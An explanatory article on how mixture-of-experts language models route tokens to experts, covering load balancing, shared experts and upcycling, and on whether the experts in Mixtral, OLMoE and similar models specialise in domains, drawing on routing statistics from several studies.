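# Whether experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in single domains

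## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them on each piece of input. This design lets engineers enlarge a model without a matching rise in the computation needed for each prediction, and it has become standard for large language models. The name suggests that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine, law or computer code. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls this idea the domain specialisation hypothesis. Whether it is true depends on how a layer chooses its experts, and the layer makes that choice for each small piece of input rather than for a whole subject.

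A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B and 2,880 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it, and after the last layer the model turns it into a prediction of the next token. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state.

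Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information from other tokens into the hidden state, so that the word "cell" gets one vector in a biology text and another in a story about a prison. The second, a feed-forward network, works on each hidden state separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length. An ordinary ("dense") model has one such network per layer, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has several, called experts, which have the same design but different numbers in their matrices. An expert only turns one vector into another, so unlike a specialist model, it can't read or write text by itself.

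The term fitted its original setting better. Jacobs and others proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and for a long time the mixture was the whole model. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made it a component of a language model, as a layer of up to thousands of experts. The layer ran once at every position in the text, and a small trainable network, the router, picked a handful of experts each time.

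### One layer, step by step

The router is a matrix $W$ with one row for each expert in the layer. It multiplies the token's hidden state $x$ by this matrix, which gives every expert a score:

$$s = Wx$$

Expert $i$ scores high when the hidden state points in roughly the direction of row $i$. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, call that row the expert's centroid. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

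$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Only these do any computation. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, the output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

The model adds $y$ to the hidden state and hands the sum to the next layer. (Real models also rescale the hidden state before the router and the experts read it, which the formulas leave out.)

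Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure for their model in *OLMoE*. Other models use variants. In Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, the router picks the top $k$ scores first and applies the softmax only to those, so the chosen experts' weights add up to 1. This changes the weights but not which experts are chosen, because the softmax preserves the order of the scores. Some recent models, including those in *Function Over Form* (2026), replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores before selecting experts.

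An alternative is expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, instead of each token going to its highest-scoring experts. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues used this method for much of their work in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). It gives every expert the same number of tokens, but it suits text generation poorly because a model that writes one token at a time has no group of tokens for its experts to choose from.

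Training adjusts the router and the experts together to improve next-token prediction. The training objective doesn't assign experts to domains such as medicine or law, so any specialisation has to emerge from training.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a layer has four experts, two of them active, and the hidden state has only two numbers, $x = (1, 2)$. Each expert's score comes from multiplying the entries of its row by the matching entries of $x$ and adding the products. Expert 1's row is $(3, -1)$, so its score is $3 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 = 1$.

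| Expert | Row of the router matrix | Score | Weight, softmax over all four | Weight, softmax over the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | not chosen |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | not chosen |

Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores, so they run and the other two stay idle. Suppose expert 3 returns $(1, -1)$ and expert 1 returns $(2, 0)$. With OLMoE's weights the layer's output is

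$$0.64 \times (1, -1) + 0.24 \times (2, 0) = (1.12, -0.64)$$

and the hidden state that goes on to the next layer is $(1, 2) + (1.12, -0.64) = (2.12, 1.36)$. With the weights as Mixtral computes them, the output would be $(1.27, -0.73)$: the same two experts, slightly louder.

If the next token in the same sentence has the hidden state $(1, 0)$, its scores are 3, 1, 0 and 2, so it goes to experts 1 and 4. Expert 3, which had the highest score for the previous token, now has the lowest.

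### A new choice for every token in every layer

The router chooses experts for each token, not for a text as a whole, though the word "expert" can obscure this. The next layer has its own router and its own experts, and it chooses again. Expert 5 in one layer is therefore unrelated to expert 5 in another.

Mixtral has 32 layers and uses two experts in each (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*), so every token passes through 64 expert networks. A medical article of 1,000 tokens therefore involves 32,000 choices of a pair. If medical tokens do go to certain experts more often, this can only be a tendency across thousands of such choices, and it can only arise because their hidden states differ from those of other tokens in a way that affects the router matrix's scores.

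The four models that recur in the research on specialisation are Mixtral, OLMoE-1B-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figures for gpt-oss-20b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the parameter counts for that model come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Parameters are the numbers set during training, and a token's active parameters are those used to process it.

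| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Possible sets of active experts in a layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 28 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | about 4.4 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 35,960 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | about 1.4 trillion | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

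Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total, although its name suggests eight separate models of 7 billion each, which would make 56 billion. The total is lower because only the feed-forward networks come in eight versions, while all tokens share the attention parts.

The range from 8 experts to 128 reflects a change in design. Dai and colleagues proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones and activating proportionally more of them, which keeps the amount of computation the same. With 16 experts and two active, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the resulting 64 gives more than 4 billion possible sets. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with the number of parameters held fixed. Going from 8 experts with one active to 32 with four active improved results by around 10% on two standard benchmarks, and going further to 64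 with eight active added only 1–2%. The finer split complicates the search for a medical expert, because eight experts process each token together and each contributes only part of the output.

### Collapse and load balancing

The formulas don't require a router to use all of its experts, and without some pressure during training it tends not to. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router chose the same few experts for almost everything, and they traced this to a feedback loop. Experts that the router favours early get more training, so they improve faster and the router scores them even higher. An expert outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the output, so a training step on that token doesn't train it. In the worked example, expert 2 learns nothing from either token, and if its score never reaches the top $k$ for any other token, it will never learn.

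Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts, four of them active for each token, and found that without load balancing the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39.8. In five runs with balancing, the busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity fell to 35.6 or 35.7. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a more extreme imbalance when they switched balancing off. In the first layer, all tokens at first went to one expert. A second expert later took a share, but most of the others remained unused while still taking up memory.

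Load balancing is the general name for any training device that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. The most common one adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a layer with $N$ experts it is

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all token assignments in a batch of training text and $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives expert $i$ over the same batch, before it discards the low scorers. With four experts in perfectly even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is ¼ and the penalty is 1. If the router has collapsed onto two of them, with half the assignments and half the weight each, the penalty is $4 \times (¼ + ¼) = 2$. The formula needs both factors because $f_i$ is a count, and training by gradients cannot adjust a count directly. It can adjust the smooth quantity $P_i$, and the count sets how hard it pushes: the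 busier an expert, the more the penalty lowers its weight. Muennighoff and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 before adding it, so that prediction remains the main aim.

Balance also matters because large models spread their experts over many processors, and an overloaded expert keeps the other processors waiting. Dai and colleagues deal with this separately by penalising imbalance between devices more strongly. They penalise imbalance between experts only weakly because, they argue, too strict a balance harms the model.

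Developers also differ in how much text they balance the experts' load over. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes earlier practice as counting the tokens sent to each expert within one sequence or within the small batch on one device, whereas its own model, like Qwen3, pools the counts across all devices. A small batch may contain text from only one or two fields, so balancing within it can limit how far experts specialise.

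Another method replaces the penalty with a separate correction added to each expert's score. Throughout training, it lowers the correction for experts that receive more than an even share of tokens and raises it for those that receive less. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says this worked as well as the penalty or slightly better in short trial runs. The developers kept the penalty anyway because the widely used software for running such models already supported it.

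### Shared experts

Some models have a few shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. The layer adds their output to that of the chosen experts. For example, a layer in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, six of which are active for each token.

Dai and colleagues added shared experts to their design, hoping to make the routed experts more specialised. They reasoned that tokens of every kind need some common knowledge, and that if each routed expert has to learn it, the model stores it many times over. A shared expert could store it once, leaving the routed experts to learn more specialised knowledge.

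Later tests have not supported using a shared expert. Muennighoff and colleagues compared four active experts out of 32 with three out of 31 plus one shared, and the version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They point out that sharing an expert also cuts the number of possible sets of routed experts from 35,960 to 4,495. The Mellum2 developers found that a shared expert reduced speed without improving quality. None of the four models in the table has a shared expert, so if a study finds that one of their experts is active on nearly every text, the router has learned to pick it.

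### Sparse upcycling

Developers can build a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense model. In sparse upcycling, they copy the dense model's feed-forward network once for each expert, put a new router with random initial weights in front of the copies, and continue training. Komatsuzaki and colleagues, who introduced the method, converted half of the feed-forward layers, usually with 32 experts in each.

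All experts in a layer start out identical, so at first it makes no difference which ones the router picks. If the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, the layer computes exactly what the dense network did, because a weighted average of identical outputs is that same output. If they add up to less, the output shrinks and the new model starts somewhat worse than the old one. The experts begin to differ only as they receive different tokens and different corrections.

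Upcycling saves computation, but estimates of how much vary widely. In the language experiments of Komatsuzaki and colleagues, a model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original computing budget to catch up with the upcycled one. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose dense model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, put the figure at about 25%. Their set-up differed in several ways, including the type of model and the routing method, and they suspect that the dense model's long training had left the copies little room to change. They trained OLMoE from scratch.

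Mixtral was probably upcycled. Muennighoff and colleagues list it among the models that reportedly were, though few details are public. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) think upcycling is the likely reason its experts show so little specialisation.

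## What it means for an expert to specialise in a domain

The domain specialisation hypothesis holds that mixture-of-experts models work well because different experts specialise in different "semantically coherent domains", such as medical text, mathematical reasoning and the translation of Romance languages. This wording and these examples date only from 2026, when Lasy and colleagues set out the hypothesis to argue against it.

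The hypothesis combines a description of the experts with an explanation of why the models perform well. Counting which tokens go to which experts can test only the description. To support the explanation, researchers would also have to show that models with more specialised experts predict better.

Lasy and colleagues distinguish this hypothesis from a broader one, that experts differ in the inputs they handle or the computations they perform. The broader hypothesis could be true even if no expert had a domain, for instance if one expert handled punctuation and another handled verbs. So failing to find a medical expert wouldn't show that the experts are interchangeable. The domain hypothesis predicts that a single concept is enough to explain what an expert does, while its rival, the superposed specialisation hypothesis, predicts that the explanation will need several unrelated concepts.

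### What the first experts divided

The idea of dividing a task among experts dates back to at least 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues) proposed training a separate network for each subtask. When a single network learns several subtasks, corrections for one disturb what it has learned for the others. With separate networks, a correction affects only the network that made the mistake. A gating network, the forerunner of the router, selects the expert for each case.

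Experts divide the work only if training makes them compete. Earlier designs blended the experts' outputs $o_i$ in proportions $p_i$ set by the gating network, and compared the blend with the desired output $d$:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\|^2$$

Jacobs and colleagues instead treated $p_i$ as the probability of picking expert $i$ alone, and averaged the experts' separate errors:

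$$E_{\text{compete}} = \sum_i p_i\, \| d - o_i \|^2$$

Suppose the desired output is 10 and two equally weighted experts return 8 and 12. The blend is exactly right, so the error is 0 and training leaves both experts as they are. The competitive formula gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. Training now pushes each expert towards 10, and if one gets closer than the other, the gating network sends it more such cases. (For their experiments they used a variant that speeds up learning in the best-fitting expert.)

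"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each recording described by two resonance frequencies. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, [i] and [I], as in "heed" and "hid", and [a] and [A] in the paper's notation. Each expert could draw only one straight line through the data. In the run described in detail, the experts at first all moved towards the same line, a compromise for all four vowels. Small differences between them then grew, until one expert separated [i] from [I] and two others shared the boundary between [a] and [A], which is slightly curved and so is fitted better by two lines than by one. The remaining experts went unused. In every run with four or eight experts, only two or three kept any real weight. The mixtures were as accurate as ordinary networks and needed about half as many passes through the data.

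Each of the original experts therefore specialised in one difficult distinction, rather than in a subject or even a single vowel. Where a distinction was hard enough, two experts shared it.

*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991), a follow-up with ten vowels, showed that the division also depends on what the gating network receives. The experts divided the vowels by tongue position when the gating network received only the resonance frequencies, but divided the same recordings by speaker, roughly into men, women and children, when it received the speaker's identity instead. The router of a language model receives the hidden state, so it can, for example, separate medicine from law only if the hidden state differs between them.

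Mixture-of-experts language models are only partly comparable to the 1991 system of Jacobs and colleagues. Their layers add up the outputs of the chosen experts, which is closer to the blending that Jacobs and colleagues wanted to avoid. Load balancing also sends inputs to experts that would have gone unused in the 1991 system, whether or not there is a distinct subtask for them.

### Exclusivity, preference and function

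Calling an expert "the medical expert" can mean several things, and people often take evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

Saying that an expert specialises in medicine may mean that it processes only medical text and that no other expert processes any. To show this, one would have to find that almost all the expert's tokens are medical and that almost all medical tokens go to that expert. In a layer that runs several experts on each token, no expert can handle a domain alone, so exclusivity can mean at most that each domain has its own group of experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model in which this is possible. The model has 32 experts, four of them active for each token, and its training text consists of eight domains of equal size, so each domain can have four experts to itself.

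In OLMoE, where eight of 64 experts are active for each token, an expert with an average load processes 12.5% of all tokens. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the main source of code makes up 101 billion of the roughly 4,060 billion tokens in the model's training data, or 2.5%. Even if an expert with an average load processed every one of those tokens, four-fifths of the tokens it processed would come from other text. An OLMoE expert therefore can't process only code if the load is spread evenly across experts.

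In a weaker sense, specialisation means preference, where the router picks the expert more often for medical text than for text in general. Researchers can establish this by counting the router's choices over enough text and comparing the counts with chance. A single striking example is weak evidence because there are so many to choose from. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so 16 domains give more than 16,000 expert-domain pairs. Lasy and colleagues therefore use individual experts as illustrations and base their argument on the distribution over all pairs in a layer.

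In the remaining sense, an expert specialises in medicine if it does something that medical text in particular needs. Routing counts can't show this, although they can rule it out, since an expert that the router never picks for medical text contributes nothing to it. The test is to disable the expert and measure how much worse the model predicts medical text and other text, then compare the results with those from disabling a different expert that is used equally often. If errors rise by the same amount on all text, the expert is important to the model but doesn't specialise in medicine.

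Preference and function can each occur without the other. Right after sparse upcycling, when a layer's experts are still identical, the new router may already select one of them more often for code, but replacing that expert with any other in the layer would change nothing. Conversely, the router might select an expert equally often for all text, even though only code depends on what the expert computes. A removal test can also miss a real function if the expert that takes over performs it nearly as well.

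Evidence that an expert helps with a particular language, task or behaviour does not show that it does nothing else, as Lasy and colleagues point out. They argue that an expert that is often active on Spanish will still have many other roles, and that Spanish will be a small fraction of its work on a broader range of text.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Studies of routing count tokens in two ways. Muennighoff and colleagues take all the tokens of a domain and ask what share of them reaches a given expert:

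$$a = \frac{\text{tokens of the domain that reach the expert}}{\text{all tokens of the domain}}$$

They call this domain specialisation. In OLMoE, chance is 12.5%. The other measure takes all the tokens that an expert receives and asks what share of them comes from the domain:

$$b = \frac{\text{tokens of the domain that reach the expert}}{\text{all tokens that reach the expert}}$$

Falke and colleagues use a version of $b$. For each expert, they take the share that comes from its main domain, then average these shares over all experts. They call the result routing purity.

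The two shares have the same numerator but can differ widely. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 10% of them code, and an expert in a layer like OLMoE's has exactly average load. The router might pick this expert for 37.5% of the code tokens, three times the chance rate.

| | Code | Other text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens that reach the expert | 375 | 875 | 1,250 |
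| Share of these tokens that reaches the expert ($a$) | 37.5% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| Share of the expert's tokens ($b$) | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Routing preference | 3 | 0.78 | 1 |

The router clearly favours the expert for code, yet 70% of the tokens the expert processes are not code. Even if the router sent it every code token, that share would still be 20%.

In Nowlan and Hinton's speaker data, the share of a group that an expert handled could be higher or lower than the group's share of that expert's speakers. One expert handled 13 of the 15 children (87%), but it also handled eight women, so children made up only 62% of its speakers. Another handled 12 women and one man, so 92% of its speakers were women, but it handled only 43% of the women in the data.

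The last row of the table gives the routing preference, which is the domain's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. For code this is 30% divided by 10%. Dividing 37.5% by the expert's 12.5% share of all tokens gives the same result, because if $q$ is the domain's share of all tokens and $l$ is the expert's, then

$$\frac{b}{q} = \frac{a}{l}$$

The preference is therefore the same whichever way one counts, but its maximum differs between models. Since $a$ can't exceed 100%, an expert with average load can reach a preference of at most 8 in OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b, and at most 4 in Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts. A preference of 3 is moderate in OLMoE but close to the maximum in Mixtral.

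The raw share $b$ also depends on how much of the text comes from each domain. Web pages make up 95% of OLMoE's training data, so an expert with no preference would draw 95% of its tokens from that one domain and look almost pure. Falke and colleagues avoid this by making their domains equal in size.

If each of the eight domains in Falke and colleagues' model had four experts of its own, every expert would have a preference of 8 for one domain and 0 for the other seven. If routing didn't depend on domain, every preference would be 1. Real text is less clear-cut, but if the domain hypothesis is true and the researcher has drawn the domains correctly, Lasy and colleagues still expect most pairs of an expert and a domain to be near 0 and a few to be at many times the average rate.

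### What counts as a domain

Drawing the domains correctly is difficult, because the hypothesis doesn't say where one domain ends and the next begins.

Researchers most often define a domain by the source of the text. The Pile, a public collection of training text, is divided into labelled parts such as arXiv, GitHub and PubMed, and Lasy and colleagues use 16 of them. These labels cover a great deal of text and need no extra annotation, but they only record where a document came from. A paper on arXiv may be about black holes or about language models. Lasy and colleagues accept that the router's own domains might span several sources, or follow syntax instead of topic. Finding that an expert is used evenly across sources therefore counts against only the version of the hypothesis in which domains and sources coincide. They add that under many plausible ways of dividing text, at least some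 of the sources should still stand out.

Exam subjects are closer to what people mean by a field. A test that covers law, anatomy and physics in multiple-choice questions also keeps the format constant. However, exam questions are short, and an expert might activate on anatomy questions but not on text written by doctors.

Falke and colleagues used languages as their domains, taking text from Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They wanted plenty of natural text and domains that differ even at the level of single tokens, and they found that the more natural a source of text is, the harder its domains are to separate. Artificial grammars separated cleanly, but models trained on them behaved oddly. Using languages gives experts the best chance of specialising in a single domain, though it is a weak test of whether they specialise in subjects such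 as medicine or law, because Wikipedia covers both in every language.

Even here, many tokens belonged to no single domain. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages. A small network that Falke and colleagues trained to identify the language from a single token alone was right 79% of the time. They then trained models with part of the routing fixed by hand. Sending every token to the experts reserved for its language gave worse predictions than letting the router learn where to send them. Predictions were best when the routing was fixed only for the half of the tokens whose language was most obvious and learned for the rest. The model had a single mixture-of-experts layer, so the exact proportion may not carry over to other models. The same difficulty arises for medicine, because a medical article consists largely of words such as "the" and "after", and it's unclear why a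 medical expert should process those.

Finally, a researcher can look for clusters in the model's own hidden states, which avoids imposing human categories on the model. This approach risks being circular, because a router picks an expert when the hidden state points in certain directions. Every expert therefore handles some region of hidden states, and if any such region counts as a domain, every expert specialises in one by definition. To avoid this, the domain has to be one that people can recognise and describe without looking at the router's choices.

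### Topic, vocabulary and format

Text sources differ in more than their subject. Code on GitHub has indentation, brackets and variable names, while papers on arXiv have formulas and citations. If a model routes GitHub text to an expert more often than it routes other text there, the cause may be any of these differences.

The counts can make an expert look specialised in code even if it does nothing that requires knowledge of programming. Suppose brackets make up 10% of the tokens in code and 1% of those in other text, and one expert processes all brackets and nothing else. In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens, it would receive 100 tokens from code and 90 from other text. Code would then make up 53% of its tokens, a routing preference of 5.3.

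Muennighoff and colleagues looked at the tokens behind experts' domain preferences in OLMoE. One expert in layer 7 is often active on both GitHub and arXiv, and the tokens that go to it most reliably include "sq", "YR" and "GHz". They conclude that this expert seems to specialise in measurements, which are common in papers and probably in code. Another expert in the same layer is among the most active on books, and its tokens include "brother", "daughter" and "husband". Muennighoff and colleagues describe specialisation by domain and by vocabulary as closely linked, because a domain usually has its own distribution of words.

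Comparing GitHub with arXiv doesn't show whether the router selects experts by subject or by vocabulary, because both differ between the two sources. The two explanations predict different routing when subject and vocabulary separate, although one could argue that a domain is little more than its vocabulary, and that an expert for medical words is therefore a medical expert. If an expert responds to medicine as a subject, the router should favour it for ordinary words in a medical article and for a patient's account of an illness that contains no technical terms. The router should favour an expert that responds to medical vocabulary for "pills" in a spam message as much as in a journal. To tell these apart, a study has to hold the words constant while changing the subject, or the reverse.

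### More micro-domains than experts

Measurements and family words are examples of what Lasy and colleagues call micro-domains, categories much finer than a field. Their own example is medical text, which they divide into anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. They use these categories to restate the question, starting from the pigeonhole principle that if there are more objects than boxes, at least one box must hold two or more.

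If a layer had exactly as many experts as there are micro-domains in its text, each expert could handle one. With fewer micro-domains than experts, some experts would duplicate each other or go unused. Real text presumably contains far more micro-domains than the 8 to 128 experts in a typical layer, so each expert has to handle several. There is no agreed count of micro-domains, but Lasy and colleagues use lists of features as a stand-in, and these give a rough sense of scale, with 32,768 entries for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. That is 512 and 4,096 entries per expert in a layer, respectively. Researchers choose the length of such lists, so the figures measure how finely text can be divided, not how many categories it really has.

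The argument rules out an expert for every micro-domain, but not experts for broad domains. A layer of 64 experts could have one for each of 20 broad fields, for example. The argument also applies only to single experts. OLMoE can form more than 4 billion different sets of eight experts, so each micro-domain could have its own set even if every expert in that set also served other micro-domains. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such sets may be easier to interpret than the individual experts in them.

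The open question is which micro-domains the same expert handles. Under the domain hypothesis, an expert handles similar ones, such as drug names, diseases and surgical procedures, which could be summed up as medicine. Under the rival account, it might handle unrelated ones, such as drug names and closing brackets.

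## How text from different fields is routed

The simplest way to test whether experts specialise by domain is to run text of known origin through a trained model and count how often the router selects each expert. Several groups have done this since January 2024, mostly with the labelled parts of the Pile, and their results seem to conflict. Mixtral's router distributes biology abstracts and philosophy papers among its eight experts in almost the same proportions, whereas one expert in OLMoE receives nearly every token from arXiv.

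### Mixtral: similar proportions for every source

In the paper that introduced Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues examined whether some experts had specialised in domains such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran test text from the Pile through the model and recorded which experts the router chose in the first layer (layer 0), a middle layer (15) and the last (31). They then calculated each expert's share of the choices for each source. If the router used all eight experts evenly, each share would be one eighth.

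Mixtral of Experts reports that, surprisingly, there was no obvious pattern by topic. In all three layers, the proportion of text sent to each expert was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers. These sources differ in both subject and format (the arXiv papers are in LaTeX, a markup language full of commands and symbols), so neither can have had much influence on how often Mixtral uses each expert.

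Only DM Mathematics, a collection of artificial mathematics problems, had marginally different proportions, mostly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because the text is synthetic and covers only a narrow part of natural language. Unusual wording would show up most in those layers, because the hidden state is close to the token just read in the first layer and to the token the model is about to predict in the last. Mathematics as a subject is a less likely cause, because arXiv papers contain plenty of it and didn't stand out.

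These counts weigh against experts preferring particular sources, and an expert with no preference can't be exclusive to one source. But the counts don't show what each expert does, and an average over a whole source can hide finer sorting. For example, an expert that took the drug names in PubMed and the Greek letters in arXiv might well receive an eighth of the tokens from each.

### How often neighbouring tokens share an expert

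Jiang and colleagues also counted how often consecutive tokens go to the same expert, for each of eight sources. The table gives the lowest and highest figures.

| | Chance | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first-choice expert | 12.5% | 13.6–14.9% | 23.6–28.4% | 19.7–26.3% |
| At least one expert in common | 46% | 44.9–49.9% | 61.6–67.0% | 44.5–53.6% |

If experts were chosen at random, the next token's first expert would fall outside the current token's pair with probability 6/8, and its second would then do so with probability 5/7, so the chance of the two tokens sharing at least one expert is 1 − 6/8 × 5/7, or about 46%. In the first layer, the measured repetition rates are close to chance. In layer 15, the first-choice expert repeats about twice as often as it would by chance. The last layer lies in between, though DM Mathematics falls slightly below chance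 there for sharing at least one expert, at 44.5%.

Jiang and colleagues were interested in these figures mainly for practical reasons. Long runs of tokens sent to one expert can overload the processor that holds it, but they also let engineers keep recently used experts in fast memory. The figures also bear on the domain hypothesis and, unlike counts by source, don't depend on anyone's labels. A broad domain usually lasts for a whole document, so if medical text had its own experts, the router would keep sending tokens to them throughout a medical abstract, wherever the borders between domains lay.

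Jiang and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens in Mixtral shared at least one expert at most 67% of the time. That is roughly the rate expected if the router picked pairs at random from five of the eight experts (70%) or from six (60%). If each domain had four experts to itself, random pairs would overlap 83% of the time, and with two experts per domain the figure would be 100%. Part of the measured repetition probably has nothing to do with topic, since the router often sends all the pieces of a split word, or a run of indentation, to the same expert.

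### OLMoE: distinctive sources stand out

In September 2024 Muennighoff and colleagues made a similar count for OLMoE and then applied the same method to Mixtral. Their measure is the share $a$ from the previous section, the proportion of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert. Chance is 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. (Jiang and colleagues drew their line for Mixtral at 12.5% because they divided by the number of choices, and each token involves two.)

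In OLMoE, many experts received well over or well under 12.5% of the tokens from particular sources. At the extreme, the first expert in layer 0 received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv. In layer 7, GitHub and arXiv often activated the same experts, so even where the router clearly treated a source differently, no expert was exclusive to that source. For C4, a general crawl of the web, the shares stayed much closer to 12.5%.

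Mixtral gave quite different results under the same measurement. Each of its experts received close to 25% of the tokens from every source in every layer, so another team's analysis confirms the original result. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that sparse upcycling is the reason for this even routing.

They also computed OLMoE's load-balancing penalty separately for several collections of text. A higher value means less even use of the experts. It was 9.09 for C4, 13.85 for GitHub and 14.48 for Wikipedia. (These values are on a different scale from the formula given earlier, where perfect balance is 1. If each token counts once for each of its eight experts, perfect balance is 8.)

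The figure for Wikipedia is unexpected because an encyclopaedia covers medicine, law and almost everything else. If experts divided text by subject, Wikipedia should use them about as evenly as the web does. Its uniform style and layout are a more plausible explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the penalty depends on how much text goes into each calculation, and a calculation over one article would reflect that article's topic.

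Muennighoff and colleagues conclude from the uneven shares that the knowledge in OLMoE's experts overlaps little. Routing counts can't establish this, because it is a claim about what the experts do, and the counts show only which experts the router selects more often for each field.

### What a share of 100% means for the expert's workload

An expert that receives almost all arXiv tokens sounds like an arXiv expert. Whether it is one depends on what else it receives, and therefore on how rare arXiv text is. In OLMoE's training data arXiv accounts for 21.1 billion of about 4,060 billion tokens, or 0.52%. If $q$ is that fraction and $l$ the expert's share of all tokens, then arXiv's share of the expert's workload is

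$$b = \frac{a\,q}{l} = \frac{1 \times 0.0052}{0.125} \approx 0.042$$

for an expert with an average load. About 4% of what it processes comes from arXiv, and 96% comes from elsewhere. Its routing preference for arXiv is nevertheless 8, the highest value possible in OLMoE at that load.

The same calculation for other shares, and for the main source of code (2.5% of the training data), gives the following.

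| Share of the source's tokens that reach the expert | Routing preference | arXiv's share of the expert's workload | Code's share of the expert's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 2 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 4 | 2.1% | 10% |
| 100% | 8 | 4.2% | 20% |

For arXiv to make up half of the expert's work, the expert would have to receive only about 1% of all tokens. That is a twelfth of the average load, and load balancing discourages such imbalances. All the sources other than general web pages, including code, papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, together make up about 5% of the training data. An expert with an average load that received all of those tokens would still spend around 60% of its work on web pages.

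OLMoE offers good evidence that text from some domains goes disproportionately to certain experts, but it rules out any expert with a normal load handling only one domain. Both can be true because a rare kind of text can depend heavily on one expert while making up only a small share of what that expert processes.

The arithmetic also explains most of the flat pattern for web text. Web pages are about 95% of the training data, so an expert's share of them has to be close to its share of all the data. For an expert with an average load, that share must be between about 8% and 13%, however the router treats the remaining 5% of the data. Muennighoff and colleagues reasonably take the even pattern for C4 as a sign that load balancing works, but the router could still distinguish between kinds of web text. Pages about medicine might go to quite different experts from pages about football without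 changing the total for C4.

### Two models that differ in how they balance the load

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two test models of 16 billion parameters each. One balanced the load across its experts with a penalty, and the other did so by correcting the experts' scores. For text from three parts of the Pile, the report gives each expert's relative load, which is the load it received divided by the load it would receive if the router used all experts equally. Experts specialised more in the model without the penalty.

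This is evidence about preference, with the small reservation that relative load equals routing preference only for an expert whose overall load is average. An expert that is heavily loaded on every kind of text has a high relative load in all three domains without favouring any of them, so a preference shows up as a difference in load between domains. The comparison covers only two models and three domains, but it shows that models of the same size can sort text by source to different degrees depending on a detail of training, so it is risky to generalise from any single model.

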